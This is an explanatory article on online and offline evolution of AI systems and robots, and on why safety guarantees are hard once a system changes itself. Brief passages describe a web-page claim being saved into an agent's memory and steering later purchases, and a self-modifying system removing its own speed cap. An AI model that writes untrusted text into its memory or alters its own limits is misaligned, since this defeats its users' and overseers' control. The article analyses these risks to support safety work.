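# Online and offline evolution of deployed AI systems, and the difficulty of guaranteeing safety when a system changes itself

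## Two ways to keep a system adapting, and what a safety guarantee must state

Online and offline evolution are two ways to keep an AI system suited to conditions that change after its release, such as when fraudsters change their methods or a robot's joints wear. In offline evolution, developers generate, test and select changes away from live use, in simulation or on stored data, and release only the result. In online evolution, the system generates, tests and adopts changes while doing its real work. "Evolution" here means any repeated process of trying changes and keeping some of them, including genetic algorithms that breed robot controllers, ordinary machine learning, and programs that edit their own source code.

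Neither idea is new. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) traces research on groups of robots that evolve in service back to about 2000. Interest has since spread to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model plans steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Yet most systems still change only between releases. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that the parameters of deployed language models typically stay fixed during use (known as frozen weights). *EvoTest* (2025), a paper on agents that improve from one attempt at a task to the next, says that people design most current agents' configurations by hand and leave them unchanged after deployment. Safety is one reason for this caution. A test result is evidence about the version tested, so once a system has changed itself, someone has to show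 that the evidence still applies.

### The loop of four steps

Every evolving system runs some form of the same loop: propose a change, evaluate it, select, and adopt. In a spam filter, for example, a training program proposes new weights for the words in a message, runs the new filter on last month's mail, compares its score with the old filter's, and installs whichever did better. The proposed version is the candidate, and the update gate is the check it must pass before replacing the current version. These steps match the standard operators of an evolutionary algorithm, which Bredeche and colleagues list as evaluation, selection, variation and replacement.

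Chen and colleagues formalize the loop for language-model agents. At step t the agent has a state A(t), made up of its parameters, memory, tools and workflows. A proposal mechanism turns the record of the last task into a set of candidate updates. A selection policy picks one of them, δ, or "no update", and an update operator U then produces the next state, A(t+1) = U(A(t), δ). Selection depends on both a score for how well the candidate seems to work and separate evidence that the change is permissible. The separate evidence is needed because a shortcut's success on one task doesn't show that the agent may use it everywhere. Even this evidence establishes only that the candidate meets the requirements somebody thought to write down at that step.

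Four kinds of thing can change:

- Parameters, the numbers that training sets. A spam filter gives the word "invoice" more weight after its user marks several such messages as junk.
- Code. A bank redesigns its website, and an assistant rewrites the script it uses to download statements.
- Instructions, the standing text that a language model reads before each task. A shop's chatbot gains the line "ask for the order number first".
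- Memory. A calendar assistant stores a note that its user takes no meetings before ten.

A change is self-modification if the system makes it and it affects the system's later behaviour. Whether a stored note matters less than a change to the parameters depends on what the system lets the note do. Chen and colleagues give the example of the claim that a certain user wants the fastest option whatever it costs. On a web page, it is a stranger's claim, but in long-term memory it becomes a preference, and as a workflow rule it can steer purchases and bookings across many later tasks.

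### Offline, online and mixed evolution

Offline and online evolution differ in where candidates are evaluated and when changes take effect. Offline evolution evaluates candidates in simulation or on stored data and applies changes at a release, while online evolution evaluates them on the live task and applies changes as the work goes on. Many systems are mixed. The robots that Bredeche and colleagues describe can start with controllers evolved offline and continue evolving in service. A machine could also test candidates in an onboard simulator and switch to the best one in the middle of a job.

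Regulators draw much the same line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines offline learning as learning where the model is frozen at the end of development, and online learning as continuous updating of the parameters on data from operation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which is static in the operating environment, from "learning AI", which is not. The FAA avoided the words "off-line" and "on-line" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection. EASA's definition is narrower than the one used here because it covers only parameters. It would exclude an agent with frozen weights that rewrites its own instructions during operation, though that agent's behaviour can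 change just as much.

If a company retrains a model every night on that day's transactions, evaluates the new model on stored data and then deploys it as a new version, the evolution is offline. Periodic retraining like this is easy to confuse with online evolution, but the classification doesn't depend on how often updates come. The FAA places the practice under learned AI, where the designer may train further on data recorded in service and deploy an update, and each new version goes through safety assurance again. A nightly job with a trivial check and no human involvement is still offline evolution, though its update gate is poor.

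Adaptation within one conversation is a separate case because its effect ends with the conversation. If a user tells a chatbot that "the office" means the one in Leeds, later replies respect this because the remark is still in the text that the model reads. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) separates adaptation during a task from learning between tasks, and *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) similarly separates methods that work within one episode from methods that carry experience into new ones. The 2025 survey calls adaptation during a task "online", so the term's meaning can differ between literatures. For safety evidence, it matters whether the change outlasts the task. A chatbot that saves the Leeds remark to a memory it reads in future conversations has modified itself.

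### What each way costs

Offline, a candidate can crash a simulated aircraft a thousand times for only the cost of electricity. Developers can also put two versions through exactly the same test, so that a difference in score reflects a difference between the versions. But the simulator, or the stored data, is a model of the world. It is wrong in places from the start, which produces the reality gap between performance in simulation and performance outside it, and it becomes less accurate as the world changes.

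Bredeche and colleagues argue that adaptation on board avoids the reality gap, since the controllers keep developing in the environment where they have to work. But in the control loop they outline, the robot builds a new controller from the ones it has received and activates it, at least for the length of a trial, before measuring how well it works. A bad controller therefore runs the robot until its score shows that it performs poorly. Spreading the trials over many robots reduces the time each one spends under poor control, and the wear that results, but some robot still has to run each bad controller.

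Live trials are also hard to repeat. Bredeche and colleagues note that researchers evolving video game characters could restart every candidate from the same position, but that this is typically infeasible for robots working on their own in the field. A mediocre controller that happens to get easy ground will therefore score well.

Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A driving model that learns from live experience all winter may get worse at summer driving, and a purely live evaluation in January would miss the loss because it covers only the conditions the model meets that day. An offline test suite can catch it by including recordings from last summer. The FAA has the same general worry that a learning AI system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance and weakens its initial safety profile.

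### How often to update: an illustration

A small model with made-up numbers helps to show how the costs pull against each other. Suppose a system is fully up to date on the day of an update, and that its loss from staleness then grows at a rate of d per day, so that t days later it is losing d × t a day. Each update costs V to validate. Over an interval of T days the staleness loss adds up to dT²/2, which makes the average daily cost

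V/T + dT/2.

As updates become rarer, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −V/T² + d/2, equal to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost, T = √(2V/d). With d = 1 and V = 50, the best interval is 10 days, at a cost of 10 a day. With V = 200, it is 20 days, at 20 a day, so quadrupling the cost of validation only halves the frequency of updates. The minimum is fairly flat. With V = 50, updating every 5 days or every 20 costs 12.5 a day instead of 10.

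If V shrinks towards zero, so does T, and continuous change is best in the model. This alone does not justify online evolution, because the model leaves out the harm that a bad update does, which is by far its most serious omission. Let a fraction p of updates carry a fault past the update gate, and let each such fault do damage H. The expected cost of an update is then V + pH. With V = 50, p = 1% and H = 15,000, the expected cost is 200, and the best interval doubles from 10 days to 20. The fraction p also depends on validation. A developer who spends less on it should expect more faults to get through, so the apparently free update with V = 0 may be the most expensive of all. If H stands for a death, an average daily cost is probably the wrong measure.

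The model also treats d as steady and known, and assumes that each update wipes out all staleness. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, explain why practitioners rarely have such numbers. They have only a few past models and datasets to go on (10 to 20 at most), they do not know how far the data will shift, and the ratio between the cost of retraining and the cost of poor predictions is hard to pin down. Their own formulation drops the fixed interval. At every time step the operator either retrains or keeps the current model, and the aim is to minimise

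eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of expected losses),

where N is the number of predictions per step, e is the cost of a unit of loss on one prediction, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN. Their method forecasts how present and future models will perform and takes the uncertainty of the forecast into account; on seven classification datasets it did better than the existing methods they compared it with. Retraining whenever a detector reports a shift in the data sounds like the obvious alternative, but Regol and colleagues find that it triggers far too many updates when retraining is expensive. Some shifts hardly matter. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures staleness by the queries that users actually make, and if those lie far from the region where the old model errs, keeping it costs little.

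### The four parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee can be checked only if it states which version of the system it covers, under which conditions, which property the system keeps, and with what confidence. "The delivery robot is safe" states none of these. A checkable guarantee would be that version 4.2 of the robot's braking software, on dry pavement at up to 6 km/h, stops the robot before it touches a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead, in at least 99.9% of such encounters. The aviation definition of reliability, which EASA adopted from an older industry guideline, has almost the same parts: an item, a required function, specified conditions and a probability, plus a period of time. In a later paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

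Verification means showing by proof, analysis or test that a system meets a written requirement. Certification means an authority accepts that the evidence is good enough for a given use. A system can be verified but not certified, for example if the authority finds the requirement too weak for passenger flights.

Verifying a learned system is difficult even when the system doesn't change. In conventional engineering, as the FAA describes it, a designer derives each low-level requirement from a higher one and can explain the connection. With a learned system, nobody can trace thousands of network weights back to a requirement about the aircraft, so verification relies largely on testing. Supporting the 99.9% figure for the delivery robot with 95% statistical confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the braking software changes, the count restarts at zero unless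 someone can argue that the change is irrelevant to the result. This testing accounts for a large part of V.

### What the guarantee can be about

A guarantee for a changing system can cover the finished version, the rule that produces changes, or the limits on what any version may do.

The most familiar kind of safety guarantee covers a finished version of the system. It suits offline evolution because that version stays fixed and can be tested before anyone relies on it. Each update needs a new guarantee, and the FAA notes that this limits how often the system can be updated.

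The FAA writes that "it is not possible to qualify each version" of a system that learns in operation, so assurance has to address the learning itself. Ideally, a guarantee about the update rule is a proof by induction: the starting version has the safety property, and the rule never replaces a version that has it with one that lacks it, so every later version has it too, including those nobody has examined. If the second step is only probable, the guarantee weakens quickly as updates accumulate. If each update independently has a 1% chance of losing the property, the chance that at least one of 100 updates does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rule itself may also change. Chen and colleagues point to designs in which the evaluator that scores the candidates evolves together with the agent, so a proof based on an earlier evaluator may not apply to the current one. The FAA treats learning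 systems as a topic of ongoing research and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

Limits on what any version of a system may do require the least knowledge of how the system changes. Engineers can cap the delivery robot's motor at 6 km/h whatever its software learns. Runtime assurance is a more elaborate case, in which a fixed monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the changing one can cause harm. For software agents, Chen and colleagues describe a scheme that sets a fixed ceiling on what a permission may ever allow and separately lists the changes to the agent under which the permission remains valid. Any other change voids the permission, even for actions well below the ceiling. Guaranteeing limits covers little, since a robot that never exceeds 6 km/h may still deliver nothing or hit a child at low speed. The system must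 also be unable to change the limit, or it could remove its own speed cap.

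## Small robots that evolve their controllers while running

Robots small enough to hold in one hand are a low-risk way to study online evolution, since a bad controller rarely causes anything worse than a collision with a wall. Even so, researchers do most of the evolving in simulation, though both simulation and evolution on the robots themselves have drawbacks.

### Breeding a controller in simulation

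A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and in this field it is often a small neural network. A genome is the list of numbers that specifies one controller, such as the strength of every connection in the network. Suppose the robot should drive towards a lamp. An evolutionary algorithm begins with a few dozen random genomes and runs each controller in a simulator for about 20 seconds. A fitness function scores each run, with higher scores for staying closer to the lamp. Genomes with high scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm combines two parents, changes a few numbers at random, and replaces a weaker genome with the offspring. After perhaps a thousand evaluations, the researchers copy the best controller onto a real robot.

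Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, explain that researchers commonly use this offline procedure because it usually takes less time and avoids wear, damage and sensors that drift out of calibration. Early attempts to evolve on hardware were slow. In the mid-1990s, Floreano and Mondada needed up to ten days of continuous running to evolve good controllers directly on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across.

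### The reality gap

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how well controllers evolved in simulation carry over to a real Khepera robot, and how much this depends on noise, the random variation in sensor readings and wheel movements. They measured the robot's sensors and wheels, fitted equations to the measurements, and evolved controllers at three noise levels: none, the measured amount, and double that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. A run consisted of 1,000 evaluations, each with two trials of 20 seconds, which would have taken about 11 hours on the robot but took an hour or less on the computer.

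The researchers then ran the controllers on the real robot and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. In obstacle avoidance, the average mark was 6.2 without noise, 8 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For the lamp task, the averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4 in the same order. The marks are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, so I would not rely on the decimals.

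The individual failures are better evidence. One controller, evolved without noise, kept circling the simulated room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path and hit things, because its network ignored the sensors on one side. In another controller, evolved with double noise, the light sensor on each side drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received too little light to drive both wheels forward. In simulation, the excess noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

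Simulator errors do more harm when a controller is evolved than when an engineer writes it by hand. If the simulator overrates a few candidates out of a thousand, those few tend to rank highest, and the search breeds from them. A high score in the simulator that guided the search is therefore weak evidence for a safety guarantee. The evidence has to come from a separate test, preferably on the robot.

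Researchers can also narrow the gap between simulation and reality by recording what the real sensors return at many positions and using those samples in the simulation. Jakobi and colleagues preferred fitted equations because they thought earlier work by Nolfi and others had sampled too coarsely. The controllers from that work transferred badly to the real robot, but a few more generations of evolution there repaired them.

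The gap did not close as computers improved. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that every simulator they tried had the problem and that none was notably more accurate than the rest. Evolution also kept producing behaviours that exploited bugs in the simulators. Simulated robots would "explode", breaking their own joints, because this threw the body forward at high speed and earned a good score for distance. Instead of trying to correct the simulator, they predict where it is wrong. A learning program uses a few tests on the real robot to estimate which kinds of behaviour the simulator models accurately, and the search then favours behaviours that both score well and seem likely to transfer. For good behaviours found this way on a four-legged robot, the real score differed from the simulated score by less than 10%, compared with over 100% for the behaviour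 that scored best in simulation alone.

Offline evolution remains the norm for these robots. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) says that evaluating thousands of controllers on physical robots is impractical, and still cites the 1995 result on noise as a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality.

### Embodied evolution, step by step

Embodied evolution removes the simulator from the loop altogether. Bredeche and colleagues define it as evolution in a group of two or more robots that runs during their working life, in parallel on all of them and with no central authority choosing which genomes survive. Each robot repeats the following loop:

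1. It reads its sensors and drives its motors under its current genome, as any robot would.
2. It scores its own performance, for example by counting the objects it has collected or the collisions it has had.
3. If another robot is close enough, the two exchange genomes, usually with their scores attached, and each stores what it receives. The review calls this step mating.
4. When a fixed time or a budget of virtual energy runs out, the robot selects parents from its store, combines and mutates them, and hands control to the offspring. The old genome is gone.

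There is no update gate before step 4. Selection comes later, when a poor score makes other robots less likely to breed from the genome. Bredeche and colleagues describe robots that partly compensate for the uneven conditions of live trials by sometimes retesting a promising controller and preferring one with a high and steady score.

A genome can also spread for reasons unrelated to the task. It has to reach other robots before they can copy it, so a controller that drives among the others has more chances to reproduce than one that works well alone at the edge. The review warns that evolution may develop such mating strategies alongside task performance, or even in ways that harm it. A safety argument therefore can't rely on the fitness function alone to show what the robots are evolving towards, because their surroundings also affect which genomes spread.

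### An hour with Thymio robots

Silva, Correia and Christensen ran one of the most thorough experiments of this kind, described in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* (2017). They used Thymio II robots, small two-wheeled machines with seven infrared proximity sensors and two ground-facing sensors, and added a Raspberry Pi computer to each. The robots worked in an arena one metre square with wooden walls.

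The odNEAT algorithm keeps a population of neural networks on board each robot. At the start, every sensor input connects directly to both wheels. Mutation changes connection strengths and adds neurons and connections, so the networks can grow. The algorithm sorts networks into species by structure to preserve varied designs. Robots in a group send each other genomes by radio.

There were three tasks:

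- In navigation, one robot had to drive fast and straight without hitting anything. Its score was the average over the trial of V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − d), where V is wheel speed, Δv is the difference between the two wheels, and d is the strongest obstacle reading, all scaled from 0 to 1. A robot driving straight at half speed with nothing in sight scores 0.5, and anything above that counted as success.
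- In homing, one robot had to find a target with a radius of 5 cm and stay on it for three seconds.
- In aggregation, three robots had to gather for three seconds in the same area, at either end of the arena.

Evolution started either from random networks or from a seed, the best controller from an earlier search in simulation. The seeds came from simulators that used perfect sensor readings, readings with modest added noise, or samples from the real sensors. The researchers made five one-hour runs for each combination of task and starting point. Each trial took about 30 seconds, so an hour allowed 120 evaluations, whereas a single run in simulation had used 100,000. The percentages of successful evaluations were as follows.

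| Starting point | Navigation | Homing | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 38.0% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Seed, perfect sensors | 9.5% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Seed, added noise | 6.5% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Seed, real sensor samples | 85.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% |

In navigation, seeds from a good simulation led to about 103 successes in 120 evaluations, compared with 46 from random networks. Seeds from the two cruder simulators led to only 11 and 8. Silva and colleagues explain that these seeds held the search in a region where good controllers are rare. Added noise did not help. This may not contradict the 1995 result, because the best noise level in 1995 matched measurements of the robot, while the Thymio simulation used a generic 5%.

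None of the differences in homing or aggregation was statistically significant, though with five runs per setup only a large difference could have reached significance. The researchers take the homing result as evidence that evolution on the robot is worthwhile even when the reality gap is wide, because it repaired controllers that had transferred badly. This seems right, but starting from random networks worked about as well, so the simulation stage brought no measurable benefit in that task.

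### A changed task and faulty motors

The researchers then took the best aggregation group and changed its task from gathering at one end of the arena to gathering in the middle. After another hour of evolution, the success rate was 11.7%, almost the same as the original 11.5%. The new fitness function rewarded the new behaviour, so the robots did not have to work out that the task had changed. If people's wishes had changed but the fitness function had not, the robots would have kept getting better at the old task.

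In a further test, the researchers limited one wheel to between 50% and 75% of its maximum speed, on one, two or all three robots. The success rate was 3.0% with one faulty robot, 11.3% with two and 14.7% with three, although one would expect more faults to make adaptation harder. The rate with one faulty robot was significantly lower than the other two.

Silva and colleagues attribute this to the exchange of genomes. Two healthy robots keep evolving controllers for healthy wheels, which make the faulty robot drive in circles, so it has to solve its problem alone. With two or three faulty robots, the search moves further from the old controllers and finds ones that cope with the fault. Yet the algorithm depends on this exchange. When the researchers switched it off in the original task, success fell from 11.5% to 2.5%.

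This account is plausible, though the researchers devised it after seeing the results. The experiment also compares evolving groups with the same kind of group before the fault. It does not include robots that kept their old controllers after the fault, so these figures don't show how much performance the robots regained by evolving.

### What the failed trials would cost elsewhere

In homing from random networks, 3.7% of the 120 evaluations succeeded, which is about 4 successes and 116 failures. The robot therefore spent about 58 minutes of the hour on failed trials. A trial failed if the robot performed poorly, whether or not it caused harm. The homing score has no term for collisions, so it does not distinguish a robot that wandered about and missed the target from one that pushed against the wall.

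The difference matters on a heavier machine. A 300-gram robot moving at 0.1 metres per second carries 0.0015 joules of kinetic energy. A 300 kg warehouse cart moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 340 joules, over 200,000 times as much. Suppose that 1% of the cart's failed trials end in a damaging collision, independently of each other. The chance of at least one such collision during the 116 failures is then 1 − 0.99¹¹⁶, or 69%. To keep that chance below 1%, no more than about one failed trial in 11,600 could do damage. 120 trials are far too few to establish such a rate, and the robot has only just generated the controllers it is trying.

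Better algorithms would reduce the number of failures. The same researchers had developed a racing technique, which cuts a trial short when the controller is clearly doing worse than past ones, but had tried it only in simulation. The technique also can't end a trial until the controller has performed poorly, and the robot may collide with something before then.

### Why real robots seldom evolve in service

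According to Silva and colleagues, online evolution is rare on real robots because it typically takes hours or days for all but the simplest tasks, and because few experiments had shown that it produces the adaptation its supporters expect. Before their work, the hardest test of adaptation on real robots was moving a light source that the robots were following. They also see catastrophic forgetting as an obstacle to practical use. Another is that when one robot switches to an untested controller, its whole group suffers, for example if three robots are pushing a crate together.

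*Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) notes that the policies of swarm robots do not usually change after deployment, although embodied evolution has been tested on real hardware more than other ways for groups of robots to learn.

Cheaper hardware has made live trials easier. Loi, Macabre and colleagues (2025), in *Pogobot*, describe a swarm robot that costs about 250 euros, with more than 200 in daily use at two Paris universities, partly for studies of social learning and evolution. But Cazenille, Macabre and Bredeche (2025), in *Pogosim*, say that testing even simple algorithms on these robots is particularly labour-intensive, and present a simulator that runs exactly the same code as the robots. *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems* (2026) studies embodied evolution in simulated four-legged robots that mate according to their location.

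Some newer work needs far fewer live trials. *RoboBridge* (2026) evolves task skills in simulation, transfers them to a real robot, and revises them after each of ten physical episodes per task. It reports that the simulated experience gave the real robot useful initial guidance. Ten episodes is far fewer than 120 trials, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the revision happens between episodes instead of during them. *Zetta ζ* (2026) describes a similar approach for robots that handle objects, in which one agent makes decisions online, others improve the system offline, and the parameters of the underlying control policy stay fixed. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting in simulation and following with controlled physical trials, because simulators leave out factors such as wear, delays and variations in contact. All three keep some live learning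 but do more of the search where a failure does little harm.

### Adaptation where nobody is watching

Bredeche and colleagues argue at the end of their review that people must be able to control how robots adapt, because robots that adapt on their own may develop in directions their users do not want. But they add that the restrictions should be as light as possible, or the robots will not learn much, and that users cannot be expected to supervise the process. Supervision may even be impossible where adaptation is most urgent. A robot surveying the sea floor, for example, meets conditions that nobody could model beforehand, and it may be out of contact when it does.

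The review suggests, only as possibilities, giving robots built-in ethical rules or having people judge examples of behaviour so that the robots can build a model of what users want. With the second approach, someone would still have to show that the model is right in situations the user never judged. Changes that are harmless in each robot may also be dangerous in a group. For example, several delivery robots that each learn to wait by a doorway could block a fire exit. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) therefore calls for future research on collective verification.

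In the Thymio experiment, both the structure and the connection strengths of the networks changed. The only check on a controller was the robot's own score, measured after the controller had run. The researchers made no safety claim about the controllers and didn't need to, because small motors and a wooden wall limited what any controller could do, even one nobody had seen yet. A robot at sea has no such wall, which is one reason to do the dangerous part of the search in simulation and let the robot adapt only within a set of behaviours prepared in advance.

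## A damaged walking robot and a self-tuning quadrotor

A robot can do most of its search offline and only a small, limited search while in use. Two well-studied examples are a six-legged robot that finds a new way to walk after losing a leg and a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) that tunes its own flight controller. The walking robot tries only gaits that its designers generated in advance, and the quadrotor tries only settings that its earlier measurements suggest are safe.

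### A map of 13,000 gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method called Intelligent Trial and Error. The robot has 18 motors and a depth camera that it uses to estimate its own speed. A gait consists of 36 numbers, such as how far and when each joint swings. Each number can take 21 values, which gives over 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, far too many for a damaged robot to search by trial. So before the robot goes into use, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites searches in simulation for a varied set of fast gaits.

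The algorithm sorts gaits by the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground, rounded to 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. This creates a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, each with room for one gait. The algorithm starts with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly copies a gait from the grid, changes a few of its numbers at random, simulates five seconds of walking, and works out which cell the new gait belongs in. It keeps the new gait if the cell is empty or if the robot walks further with it than with the gait already there. The grid can therefore hold a slow gait that hardly uses the left middle leg, because the algorithm compares it only with gaits that use the legs similarly. The robot may need that gait if the leg breaks.

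Simulating 40 million gaits took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and left about 13,000 in the map. The simulated robot was never damaged, so nobody had to predict which parts would break.

### How the robot chooses its next gait

The search on the real robot starts when its performance drops by an amount that the user has set. At first, the robot has only the map's predictions, which describe an intact robot. It corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses measurements at some points to give a prediction and an uncertainty for every other point. Here the model estimates the difference between simulated and real speed. After one test, the new prediction for any gait is roughly

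map speed of that gait + similarity × (measured speed − map speed of the tested gait).

The similarity between two gaits runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how differently they use the legs. With the settings Cully and colleagues chose, it is about 0.75 if one leg's time on the ground differs by a quarter, and about 0.06 if one leg never touches the ground in one gait and always touches it in the other.

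One bad trial can rule out a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.06, a shortfall of 0.24. The prediction for a similar gait with a map speed of 0.29 then falls to 0.29 − 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.11, while the prediction for a very different gait falls only from 0.27 to about 0.26.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of prediction + 0.05 × uncertainty. Because the factor is small, the robot favours gaits that should work well over gaits that would mainly reduce uncertainty, since most of the exploring was already done in simulation. The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map, or after 20 tests. Predictions tend to fall when gaits turn out slower than expected, so the robot can stop at a gait it would have rejected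 at the start.

Cully and colleagues made 40 runs in each of six conditions, using each of eight separately generated maps for five runs. The table gives the median speed of the gait found and the speed of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
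| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 95% of searches took no more than 16 trials and 134 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials. These results are much better than what the Thymio robots achieved in an hour, but those robots evolved new controllers while in use, whereas this one picked from a finished collection.

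The collection also limits what the robot can recover from. The researchers tested the method on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints. The arm succeeded in every run with 12 of the combinations, but in only 60% and 80% of runs with the other two. In those two cases, the collection lacked the movements that would have compensated for the damage.

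### What the trials can do to the robot

Intelligent Trial and Error does not guarantee what happens during the trials. Some kinds of damage could make the hexapod flip over, which made its speed estimate unreliable, so the researchers set implausible readings to zero. The algorithm then treated a fall as a slow gait, which is good enough for a small, sturdy robot.

*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) examines the problem for the iCub, a fragile humanoid robot that costs about 250,000 euros. The researchers simulated an iCub that had to crawl with locked or bent joints, and counted a trial as unsafe if the total contact force passed a set limit. With the original method, the median run had about 29 unsafe trials out of 30. The exact figure depends on the limit, which they chose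 after preliminary experiments. But the cause is general, since fast crawling tends to involve hard impacts and the method rewards only speed.

The safer version also stores contact forces in the map, and multiplies each behaviour's expected improvement by its estimated probability of being safe. This reduced unsafe trials to fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage and 14 for the fourth. Unsafe trials can still happen because a large enough expected improvement can outweigh the risk. A behaviour with an expected improvement of 0.10 and a 50% chance of being safe scores 0.05, which beats a behaviour that is certain to be safe but has an expected improvement of only 0.04.

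Trials also affect each other. A robot that stumbles in one trial begins the next from wherever it landed, and a gait that works for a second may fail over a longer walk. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) simulates a hexapod that is not reset between trials. Before the damage, the method runs each candidate gait many times in a row to learn how well it keeps performing. After the damage, it ranks gaits by their estimated performance minus part of the uncertainty.

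In 108 simulated tasks, the share of runs that ended in very poor walking was 27.8 percentage points lower with Kim's method than with one modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, and 17.6 points lower than with no adaptation. The older style of search therefore produced very poor walking more often than leaving the gait unchanged. The comparison is not entirely fair to the original method, because Kim gave every method only 24 candidate gaits and did not reproduce the 2014 algorithm exactly. It still suggests that a few short trials can lead a damaged robot to adopt a worse gait than the one it had. Kim claims no formal safety guarantee.

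### Trying only what is probably safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation applies a safety limit to each trial. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems in which even one bad trial is unacceptable, such as choosing electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal injury. The user chooses a performance threshold. The algorithm keeps a lower confidence bound for each setting, a value that the true performance very probably exceeds, and may try a setting only if its lower bound is at or above the threshold.

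SafeOpt finds a lower bound for an untested setting by taking the lower bound of a known setting and subtracting the most that performance could fall over the distance between the two settings. Suppose the threshold is 0, a known setting has a lower bound of 1.5, and performance changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A setting 1 unit away has a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the rule allows it. A setting 2 units away has a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the rule forbids it, even though it may be excellent.

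The forbidden setting can become available later. If tests of the setting 1 unit away raise its lower bound to 1.2, the setting beyond it has a bound of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and the algorithm may try it. This is how the safe set grows outwards. Within it, SafeOpt identifies settings that might be the best and settings whose results might show that further ones are safe, then tests the most uncertain of these. It seeks only the best setting it can reach safely, so it never crosses a band of bad settings to reach a better one.

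Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial stays at or above the threshold and the algorithm comes close to the best reachable setting. Because this probability covers all the trials together, the risk does not add up with each update, unlike in the earlier example of 100 updates with a 1% risk each.

### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied the method to a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two numbers that set how strongly the quadrotor reacts to position errors and to its speed. In each test, the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways and was scored over five seconds on its accuracy and effort. The algorithm started with a stable but sluggish controller and could choose from 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, some of which would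 certainly have crashed the quadrotor.

After 30 flights, the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without testing any setting below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, which was unstable.

The experiment used a slightly different rule from the one in the proof. The researchers had no good value for the maximum rate of change, so they set the lower bound at the Gaussian process's prediction minus two standard deviations. They also chose the model's settings by hand, including how quickly they expected performance to vary and how noisy they expected the measurements to be. They recommend cautious settings, which require more flights. The safety claim therefore depends on their judgement about these settings. The flights alone are weak evidence, because a method that failed in 10% of flights would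 still have about a 4% chance of completing 30 without a failure.

### The assumptions, and what a changing world does to them

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on five assumptions that matter here:

- The starting setting is safe. This is hard to ensure after damage. Papaspyros and colleagues did not use SafeOpt for this reason, since a robot with an unknown fault may have no setting that anyone knows to be safe.
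- Performance changes by no more than a known amount per unit of distance between settings. A cracked propeller could make the quadrotor much more sensitive to the same adjustment.
- The performance function is smooth enough for the model. The proof expresses this as an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness.
- Measurement errors average zero and stay within a known range. A steady wind breaks this if it pushes every score in the same direction.
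- The function does not change. Wear, a heavier load or a weakening battery can all change it.

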